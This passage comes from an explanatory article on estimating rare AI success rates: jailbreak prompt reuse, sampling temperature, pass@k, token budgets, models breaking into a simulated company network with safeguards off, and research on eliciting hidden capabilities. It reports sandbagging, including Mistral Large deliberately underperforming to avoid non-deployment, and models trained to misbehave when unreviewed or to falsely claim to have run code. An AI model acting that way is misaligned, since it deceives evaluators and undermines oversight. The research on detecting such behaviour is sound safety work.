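A user who searches for a working prompt can reuse it once they find it, so their attempts are not all drawn from D. In the example with five perfect prompts among 100,000, a user drawing at random needs 20,000 tries on average to find one, and every attempt with that prompt then succeeds. If the user posts the prompt and one person in a thousand copies it, the average success probability rises from 0.005% to about 0.1%. In the other example, which had the same average, the best prompt works only 2% of the time, so copying it cannot raise the average above 2%.

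The effort of searching for a wording that gets a harmful answer depends on what the user can observe. Angell and colleagues had the model's weights, so they could estimate each wording's probability and compare them. Someone who sees only the answers would not know in advance how likely each of the 25 wordings was to work. They would need about 670 tries on average to get one harmful answer from the wording with a probability of 0.0015, and about five from the wording with a probability of 0.19.

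The average limits how common good prompts are. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts that succeed with probability t or more is at most p̄(D)/t. If the average is 0.005%, at most 1 in 10,000 prompts, weighted by how often users send them, can work half the time or more. But a prompt that no one has sent yet has no weight in D, so it can have any success probability without changing the average.

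## Temperature, repeated attempts and token budgets

Once the prompt is fixed, whoever runs the model still chooses how it samples tokens, how many attempts it gets and when each attempt stops. These choices can change the chance of success by many orders of magnitude, even though the weights and the task stay the same.

### How temperature changes a long run

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

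pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over the whole vocabulary.

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose an agent has to make 25 choices between two options. At twenty of these steps it needs the ordinary option, which has probability 0.99 at temperature 1. The other five steps call for an unusual move, which has probability 0.01. The chance of getting all 25 right at temperature 1 is

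0.01⁵ × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 8 in 100 billion. At temperature 2, the sampler takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The unusual move then has probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.995), or 0.091, and the ordinary one 0.909. The agent now succeeds about 9 times in 10 million, more than 11,000 times as often. Under greedy decoding it never makes an unusual move, so it never succeeds.

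| Temperature | Each unusual move | Each ordinary move | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Raising the temperature makes the agent more likely to choose correctly at the five unusual steps and less likely at the twenty ordinary ones. The probability of completing the task peaks at a temperature of about 3.3, where the agent picks the unlikely option a fifth of the time, as often as the task requires it. Above that temperature the probability falls, and at infinite temperature the agent picks either option with equal probability at every step.

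High temperatures reduce success much more when the vocabulary is as large as a real model's. Suppose the needed token has probability 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens, giving each a probability of one in five million. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots for the other tokens add up to about 22, compared with about 1 for the needed token, so the needed token's probability falls from 99% to about 4%. An agent would then complete twenty such steps roughly once in 10²⁷ runs. Real models concentrate the leftover probability on fewer tokens, so their success rate falls less than this.

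Many samplers also discard the least likely tokens, which prevents some errors but can make success impossible. At temperature 1, a sampler that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95% would discard the 1% option in the example, so the agent would fail however many times it ran.

The best temperature depends on the task. If all 25 steps needed the 99% option, the agent would always succeed under greedy decoding, 78% of the time at temperature 1 and 9% of the time at temperature 2. If most tasks in a benchmark are like that, an evaluator who tunes the temperature for the best overall score will choose a low one, and the agent will almost never complete the task with five unusual moves. To find the best-configuration probability for one task, the evaluator has to tune the temperature on that task.

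Raising the temperature can have a mild average effect over many prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent a model the same safety-test prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. Failures rose from about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Most of these failures probably did not depend on a long series of unlikely choices. The average can also hide larger changes on single prompts.

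### When k attempts multiply the chance by k

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It became a standard measure after Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the programming model Codex. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p,

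pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to kp as long as kp is well below 1, so a thousand attempts make success about a thousand times more likely. At temperature 2, the agent in the example has a 0.09% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts and a 61% chance in a million. At temperature 1, its chance in a million attempts is 0.008%. Under greedy decoding it has no chance, because every attempt repeats the same failure.

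Chen and colleagues also gave a formula for estimating pass@k from n runs with c successes. It calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With one success in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. With no successes it is zero for every k up to n, so the formula cannot reveal a small chance that the original runs missed. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, presumably because a higher temperature makes the attempts differ more.

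The independence assumption is reasonable for fresh runs of one configuration on one task, but not for an average over tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves 1% of a benchmark on the first attempt. If it has a 1% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it will solve about 63% of them with a hundred attempts at each. If it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, it will still solve 1%. For a given average p, any variation in p between tasks lowers pass@k.

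A missing tool or a misleading instruction can also make every attempt fail for the same reason, much like the hidden coin flip in the milestone example. Changing the configuration may then help far more than running another thousand attempts.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy if the task is to make a program pass its tests, and much harder if the task is to give the best medical advice.

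### One long run or ten short ones

A fixed number of tokens can pay for one long run or several shorter ones. Write p(b) for the chance that a run with budget b succeeds. Splitting a total budget B into k independent runs gives

1 − (1 − p(B/k))ᵏ,

which is about k × p(B/k) when the chances are small. If doubling a run's budget more than doubles its chance of success, the long run is better. If it less than doubles the chance, the short runs are better.

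For example, suppose a run of one million tokens succeeds 0.1% of the time and a run of ten million succeeds 5% of the time. Ten short runs then have about a 1% chance of at least one success, against 5% for the long run. If the long run succeeded only 0.3% of the time, the ten short runs would be better. If the task needed at least two million tokens, no number of one-million-token runs would succeed. A large pass@k experiment with a tight token cap can therefore produce thousands of failures that provide very little evidence about what the model could do with more tokens.

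### What larger budgets added

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the budget matters in practice. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models before and after release. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

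- TerminalBench, which has agents carry out tasks on a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics
- the hard part of HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many fields

They added existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. One is a set of 71 short challenges, which ten models attempted, and the other is The Last Ones, a 32-milestone simulated attack on a company network, which five models attempted. Together, the seven benchmarks covered twelve models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

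The six main models used the same simple scaffold. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary so the agent could continue. The agent could submit up to 999 answers. To prevent loops, the run stopped if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task in the main experiment five times under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the agent learned whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, received a partial score. In the second, it learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. They had data for the cybersecurity tasks only from the first condition.

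A run was counted as a success from its first correct answer onwards, even if the agent later changed its answer. One long run therefore also shows what would have happened with each smaller budget, as long as knowing the budget does not change the agent's behaviour. This scoring rule also means that the measured curve can never fall. Counting only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered the solve rates on most benchmarks.

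The table compares the tested budgets with the largest budgets that evaluators usually allow. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
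| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are imprecise, with margins of ±11 and ±10 points, and FrontierMath had only twelve tasks.

TerminalBench scores rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores did. The gain in points was small because the usual budget was already large, and the tested one was only 37% larger. The estimated rate is rough because it comes from such a narrow range of budgets, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap.

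McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if its slope at the cap was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this rule, all ten models were also still improving on the short cybersecurity challenges at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. For these models, the score at the cap is a lower bound on what the same scaffold could achieve with more tokens.

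On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A comparison at a small fixed budget can therefore miss part of the difference between old and new models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably, and improved less consistently in the number of tokens used per solution.

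On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. This difference matters when matching a test to its users, because an agent that writes code can usually run it to see whether it works, but a person who asks a difficult factual question may have no way to check the answer.

### Where more tokens stopped helping

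Some of the plateaus are good evidence that extra tokens would not have helped under the same protocol. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing, so an evaluator using this scaffold would gain very little from longer runs.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the reasons runs stopped are more informative than the shape of the curve. With feedback, 68.7% of runs found a correct answer, 31.0% ended because the agent kept giving equivalent answers, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so raising the cap would have affected only that 0.3%. The agents that kept repeating answers had stopped producing new ideas, at least with this prompt and scaffold.

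McFadyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer runs made performance worse. In their own runs without feedback, models on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. So a larger budget does not always help the user, even though a curve that plots the best answer so far cannot fall.

A plateau in tokens per run can still leave room for gains from separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues took the full token cap for each benchmark and compared one run that used all of it with ten independent runs that each used a tenth:

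| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

HealthBench scores improved the most with repeated attempts, though they improved hardly at all with longer runs. In this comparison, an answer was a success if it scored above the median, and only one of ten answers had to succeed for the task to count as solved. A patient given ten different answers would still have to work out which one to trust.

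The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had a 30% chance of success in each short run, ten runs would have solved 97% of them. Many of the unsolved tasks must therefore have had a much lower chance per run.

On FrontierMath, splitting the token budget made GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 perform slightly worse. These were among the newest of the six models, and newer models generally benefited less from splitting. A rule for splitting the budget that works best for one generation of models may therefore understate the next generation's performance.

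These plateaus don't establish an upper limit for every scaffold. The study used a single general-purpose scaffold and deliberately simple methods, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. But someone might find a better setup for almost any test, so that possibility alone is weak evidence. On HealthBench, anyone who expects a large gain from longer runs needs to explain what the new setup would do differently.

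### A hardened network that one model never broke into

In December 2026 AISI published a test in which models had to take administrative control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security experts had reviewed the design, and the builders had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

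Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, these results imply, with 95% confidence, success probabilities of at least 78% and 76% under the test's conditions.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes into failures.

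A token cap could have had an even larger effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's quickest run cost about $50. If this was also the cheapest run, and its price per token was similar to that of the median run, it used about 22 million tokens. In that case, AISI would have recorded twelve failures with the 10-million-token cap that McFadyen and colleagues used for TerminalBench. A correct analysis would then have put the success probability below 22% with 95% confidence, compared with at least 78% under the budget AISI actually allowed.

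AISI's result depends on several other conditions, and they point in different directions.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which in public use make them refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI then launched with tighter safeguards. Thesis9 reports that approved security users can access a more permissive version, with monitoring. The result therefore applies best to someone who can remove or get around the safeguards. An ordinary user's chance of success, which these runs do not measure, could be far lower.

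The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. An agent could therefore make an easily detected mistake and keep its progress, whereas active defenders might have forced it to start again.

The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but a configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, and Thesis9 compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold. An outsider would have to pass an extra milestone to get that far, and AISI's runs provide no estimate of how often a model would pass it. The next version of the test will measure the two starting points separately.

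Zorz lists further differences from real networks. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well with the simulation software, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The models were also held back by having no internet access or human help. AISI notes that better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the best-configuration probability on this task, as long as the elicitation set includes the tested configuration, with safeguards off. The test did not cover public users or attacks on networks with defenders, so the results give no floor for success in those cases.

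GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are even harder to generalise from. If AISI ran it twelve times, as it did GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% upper limit on its success probability would be 22%. If AISI ran it five times, the limit would be 45%. Both limits apply only to AISI's settings, and AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

That caveat deserves some weight because Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old turns. OpenAI reports that the same two settings cut output tokens sixfold, so a fixed cap on output tokens would have lasted about six times as long. Results on a puzzle game are a poor guide to performance on a computer network, and the settings may not help Sol on Zero Energy. Testing that would take another set of runs.

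## Models whose abilities appear only after the right prompt or training

AISI recorded only failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and no one knows whether a better setup would have changed that. If elicitation fails on an ordinary model, the skill may be missing or the method may be weak. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models with a hidden skill. They know how well such a model performs when the skill is available, so they can measure how much of that performance each elicitation method recovers.

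Most of this work is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish sandbagging that a developer instructs or trains a model to do from sandbagging that arises from objectives the model acquired in training. Skills can also stay hidden without any strategy. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention language models that gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

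### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills by training what they call password-locked models. To lock a model's programming skill, they trained it on two sets of examples. In one, each programming problem came with an answer from a much weaker model. In the other, a password appeared before and after the problem, and the answer came from a strong model. The trained model learned to write strong answers when the password was present and to imitate the weak model otherwise.

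For programming, the locked model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Deepseek, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. The team also locked the ability to do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and explain mistakes in code. By design, a locked model without the password scores about as well as the weak model, which means it scores very badly in mathematics.

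Adding the password to a prompt changes the model's configuration, so an evaluator cannot infer the success rate with the password, even from a precise estimate of the rate without it. Guessing the password would also be impractical. A password of eight random letters, for example, would have about 209 billion possibilities.

The password gives no help with the problem itself, unlike a prompt that contains the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues count a capability as present if the model shows it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but cannot include a French–English dictionary. They acknowledge that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has found.

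### One demonstration is often enough

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the skills without the password. They fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions from another source, such as GPT-4. On the tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution.

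Training on problems from one locked subject also usually restored the skill in other locked subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject the team had never locked did not help much.

Locked models trained on solutions from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many solutions they trained on. An evaluator whose demonstrations are worse than the model's hidden ability can therefore badly underestimate that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

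Evaluators who have no demonstrations but can check answers can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model does when it succeeds. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the software kept the 64 best attempts, and the model trained on those before the next round. This method needs some successes to start from. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, there is a 47% chance of at least one success in the first round. If it succeeds once in a million, that chance is 0.06%, and the chance of any success in 50 rounds without improvement is still only about 3%.

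In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill when the imitated answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics and failed when the team had trained the model to produce random tokens without the password. The success rate without the password therefore largely determined whether reinforcement learning could work, but it mattered much less when someone had a good demonstration.

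### Locks that resist prompting

Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to protect their locks against clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) adapted circuit-breaking to build models that are harder to unlock. Password-locking trains a model to write weak answers, whereas circuit-breaking pushes the model's internal activations away from those that lead to good answers, unless the password is present.

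On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, while steering the activations failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had validated prompting on multiple-choice questions would therefore have been wrong to rely on it for programming. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

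The results of prompting are harder to interpret when the evaluators do not know which models hide something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading outputs, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly.

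The second team had expected sandbagging models to improve more than the others when it varied the prompt. But one sandbagger, codenamed Cedar, improved less than some of the harmless models. Those models often did better with prompts that should have made no difference, including Bible verses. Cedar's outputs contained nothing suspicious either, because its makers had trained it to imitate a real weaker model rather than to make deliberate mistakes.

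The team also wrongly suspected one of the harmless models because it performed worse than they expected. It was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. A model may score below expectations simply because it is less capable than people assumed.

### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights should not normally improve its answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that it might improve those of a sandbagging model if the noise disrupts whatever suppresses a skill before it disrupts the skill itself. They added small random numbers to the weights, increased the noise in about a hundred steps, and repeated the process with five sets of random numbers. They then divided the best score by the score without noise.

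The table gives some of their results. For the two password-locked models, "ordinary" means with the password and "underperforming" means without it.

| Model and test | How the model underperforms | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | instructed to | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | instructed to | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Deepseek-7B, school mathematics | password-locked | 1.00 | 5.0 |
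| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | password-locked | 1.01 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | incentive only | 1.08 | 1.5 |

Random guessing could account for part of the largest ratio. A score cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio this large means that Phi-3-medium, which had been instructed to answer wrongly, started below 10%. Most of the questions had four options, so noise that merely made the model guess would have raised its score to about 25%. Guessing would barely raise scores on mathematics problems with open answers, where random guesses are almost always wrong.

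In the Mistral Large test, the instructions were to perform as well as possible, but a developer's note among the files said that a model that did too well at mathematics would not be deployed. The model got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and its written reasoning often mentioned the need to stay below the threshold. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and their reasoning did not mention the note. If each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, a version would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 tries. The chance of at least one perfect score among 500 noisy versions would be about 1 in 400.

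Noise is also better evidence of existing ability than training is, because it contains no information about the task. Evaluators add at most nine bits of information when they choose the best-scoring of 500 versions. That is far too little to specify the numerical answers to 30 problems, so Mistral Large must have had the ability already.

Niyigaba and colleagues removed parts of the network more selectively. They compared how a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, worked together when the model was instructed to answer correctly and when it had an incentive to fail. In all four models they tested, switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most raised the failing model's scores more than switching off random heads did. It lowered scores by at most 1.25 percentage points when the same models were instructed to answer correctly. But the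 comparison requires a prompt that gets the model to perform at its best, and an evaluator facing real sandbagging may not have one.

A lack of improvement is weaker evidence than an improvement. Tice and colleagues expect noise to work less well on harder tasks, where it may damage the skill as easily as whatever suppresses it.

### When a demonstration teaches the skill

Fine-tuning recovers more ability than noise or prompting, but it may also add ability the model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour already within reach more likely from training that extends what the model can do. Good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced without them. The score after fine-tuning would then overstate the original model's ability.

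In a later phase of the contest, Taylor and colleagues let the second team train the models, still without telling it which ones were sandbagging. For each model and test, the team fine-tuned on one transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved a task. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose higher than they had with its password. The team ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. The researchers trained it on them afterwards, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 when it was given its password.

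The extra 22 points have at least two possible explanations. Oak may have learned something about the exercises from the transcript, or it may have had more ability than the password brought out. The contest's results do not show which is right. Harmless models also improved in some cases, one of them by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

Noughts and crosses is a much clearer case of teaching. After training on one winning game, most models improved a lot, many to nearly 100%, whether or not they had a hidden skill. The computer opponent always made the same move in a given position, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstrated moves.

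A claim that a model has a small probability of success applies to a particular set of prompts and training methods, called the elicitation set. If that set includes fine-tuned copies of the model, a skill that appears after training on one demonstration counts against the claim, even if the training taught it. If the claim covers only people who send prompts, a skill taught by training doesn't count against it, so evaluators need to know how much of the improvement came from the training data.

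### Counting what the training data supplied

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends him the answers one at a time, using a code that uses few bits for answers the model assigns high probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the number of bits she sent measures how much of the answers the model failed to predict as it trained.

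Some of those bits tell Bob nothing useful about new questions. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what it would cost to send the same number of fresh answers with the finished model. The remainder is the excess description length:

excess description length = total bits for the training answers − n × average bits per new answer after training,

where n is the number of training answers. It estimates how much information the training moved from the data into the model, counting only information that helps with new questions.

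For example, suppose three models start by guessing on questions with four options, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. The first model has the skill but does not use it until it sees one example, after which each answer takes 0.1 bits. The second has to learn the skill, and the number of bits per answer falls steadily from 2 to 0.1 over a hundred examples. The third trains on random answers and learns nothing that helps with new questions.

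| | Skill already there | Skill learned | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for 100 training answers | 11.9 | 105 | 200 |
| Bits for 100 new answers after training | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Excess description length | 1.9 | 95 | 0 |

The first two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed fifty times as much information.

A couple of bits can be enough because they only have to select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply to give.

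The same research group measured this on real models in a 2026 companion paper, *Bits That Count*. When a model already had the skill, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Donoway and colleagues' summary reports that, as the training set grew, the amount of information per example fell from the start when the model already had the skill, but rose at first when the model had to learn it. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the tasks included arithmetic and reasoning. In a controlled test, the researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication beforehand. A later task that would otherwise have required teaching then behaved like elicitation and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

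An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025), instead measured how much of the model had to change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance difference between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a few lines of text. Most of what produced the improvement must therefore already have been in the billions of parameters that did not change.

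These counts rebut much of the objection about teaching. Suppose a written solution to a programming problem has 300 tokens, and encoding it with the locked model takes one bit per token on average. The solution then contains 300 bits, too few to encode a general ability to solve the roughly 770 other programming problems on which Greenblatt and colleagues tested their models. Where a locked model recovered most of its programming skill from one solution, it had almost all of that skill before it was given the solution.

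The argument fails for simple skills, because they may take only a small amount of information to learn. Four moves in noughts and crosses can be written in fewer than 13 bits. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to produce rare words, and picking one token from its vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 16 bits. In both cases training supplies the whole answer while adding very little information. Evaluators therefore have to compare the number of bits training adds with the minimum needed to describe the skill, and nobody knows that minimum precisely for most interesting skills.

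Excess description length also differs from the minimum KL divergence that makes a rare event common. A long demonstration may contain many surprising tokens unrelated to the skill, such as a fixed phrase before each answer. Learning the phrase counts as useful information, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, because an inefficient method needs more examples to reach the same performance. A high excess description length therefore doesn't prove that the skill was missing.

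### Training a control model on the same examples

Another way to separate eliciting from teaching is to give the same training to a model known to lack the hidden trait. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for behaviours such as flattery and leaving out safety warnings. They trained five models, each to misbehave in one way when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and five control models that always behaved well.

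Ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 answers from each model, did not distinguish the models with a hidden behaviour from their controls. The team then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable parameters. When that share was 5%, all five models with a hidden behaviour learned it faster than their controls. Neither group learned anything when the share was too small, and the gap closed when it was too large because the controls could then learn the behaviour as well.

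The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had deliberately built in. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it attack the user angrily or recommend hard drugs. For the false claims about code, training 5% of the adapter (a small set of added weights) produced 64% of the effect of training all of it, but for the other two behaviours it produced none.

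The models were able to do all of these things, and the experiments measured how inclined they were to do them. Applying the method to skills would be harder, since the control should lack the skill but otherwise learn at the same speed. A smaller model usually lacks more than one skill, and a company's strongest model may have no suitable control. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also needs examples of whatever the evaluator is looking for.

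### How far locks resemble real sandbagging

A password lock is a simple rule recently trained into a finished model, and such changes may be unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models (18 million parameters) on sequences of simple functions. Some had the lock from the beginning of training, and others got it at the end. Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked at the end, though the amount was still small.

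Other differences also make skills easier to bring out in locked models. With the password present, a locked model usually learned to imitate a version of the same base model that the team had trained to be good at the task, so the hidden skill was probably easy to bring out. A skill picked up in passing from general training data might take more effort. The weak answers also came from a model that had itself trained on strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on that a natural case might not provide.

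Deliberate sandbagging could be easier to overcome than a lock, because a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer may leave a written record, as Mistral Large did. It could also be harder, because the model might recognise an attempt at elicitation and resist it, which a fixed rule cannot do. Taylor and colleagues mention both possibilities and advise caution about their own success with single demonstrations.

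That success also depended on having a demonstration of the specific task on which the model underperformed. Training Cedar on one test usually raised its scores on others, because it underperformed broadly, but this did not work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training the models on examples of answering requests they might otherwise refuse improved neither sandbagger's scores. An evaluator who cannot solve the dangerous task, and has no stronger model to solve it, would lack the demonstration that the only reliable method required. Even a good human solution may be a poor guide if, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests, the model's best strategy is one that people would not use.

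Finally, a lock hides only the abilities a model shows when given the right prompt. Unlocking the model does not show what it could do with a debugger, a better scaffold or a larger budget.

### What a one-in-a-million success rate leaves open

Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem once in a million runs with a plain prompt. A weak model could have that success rate, and so could a strong model trained to imitate it. Because the training aims to reproduce the weak model's rate, a low rate is not evidence that the model is weak rather than trained to imitate a weak one.

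The rate still describes the results that people who have to use that prompt can expect. It also predicts how much sampling it would take to improve the model from its own successes, since finding the first one would take about a million runs. Someone with a password or one good solution would not need those runs, and the experiments with locked models suggest that they could recover most of a hidden skill almost immediately. The same solution would help a model without the skill very little, unless the skill was simple enough to learn from one solution. The two models therefore differ in how much outside information they need to succeed, which the success rate with a plain prompt does not measure.

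## Turning failed attempts into a claim about what a model can do

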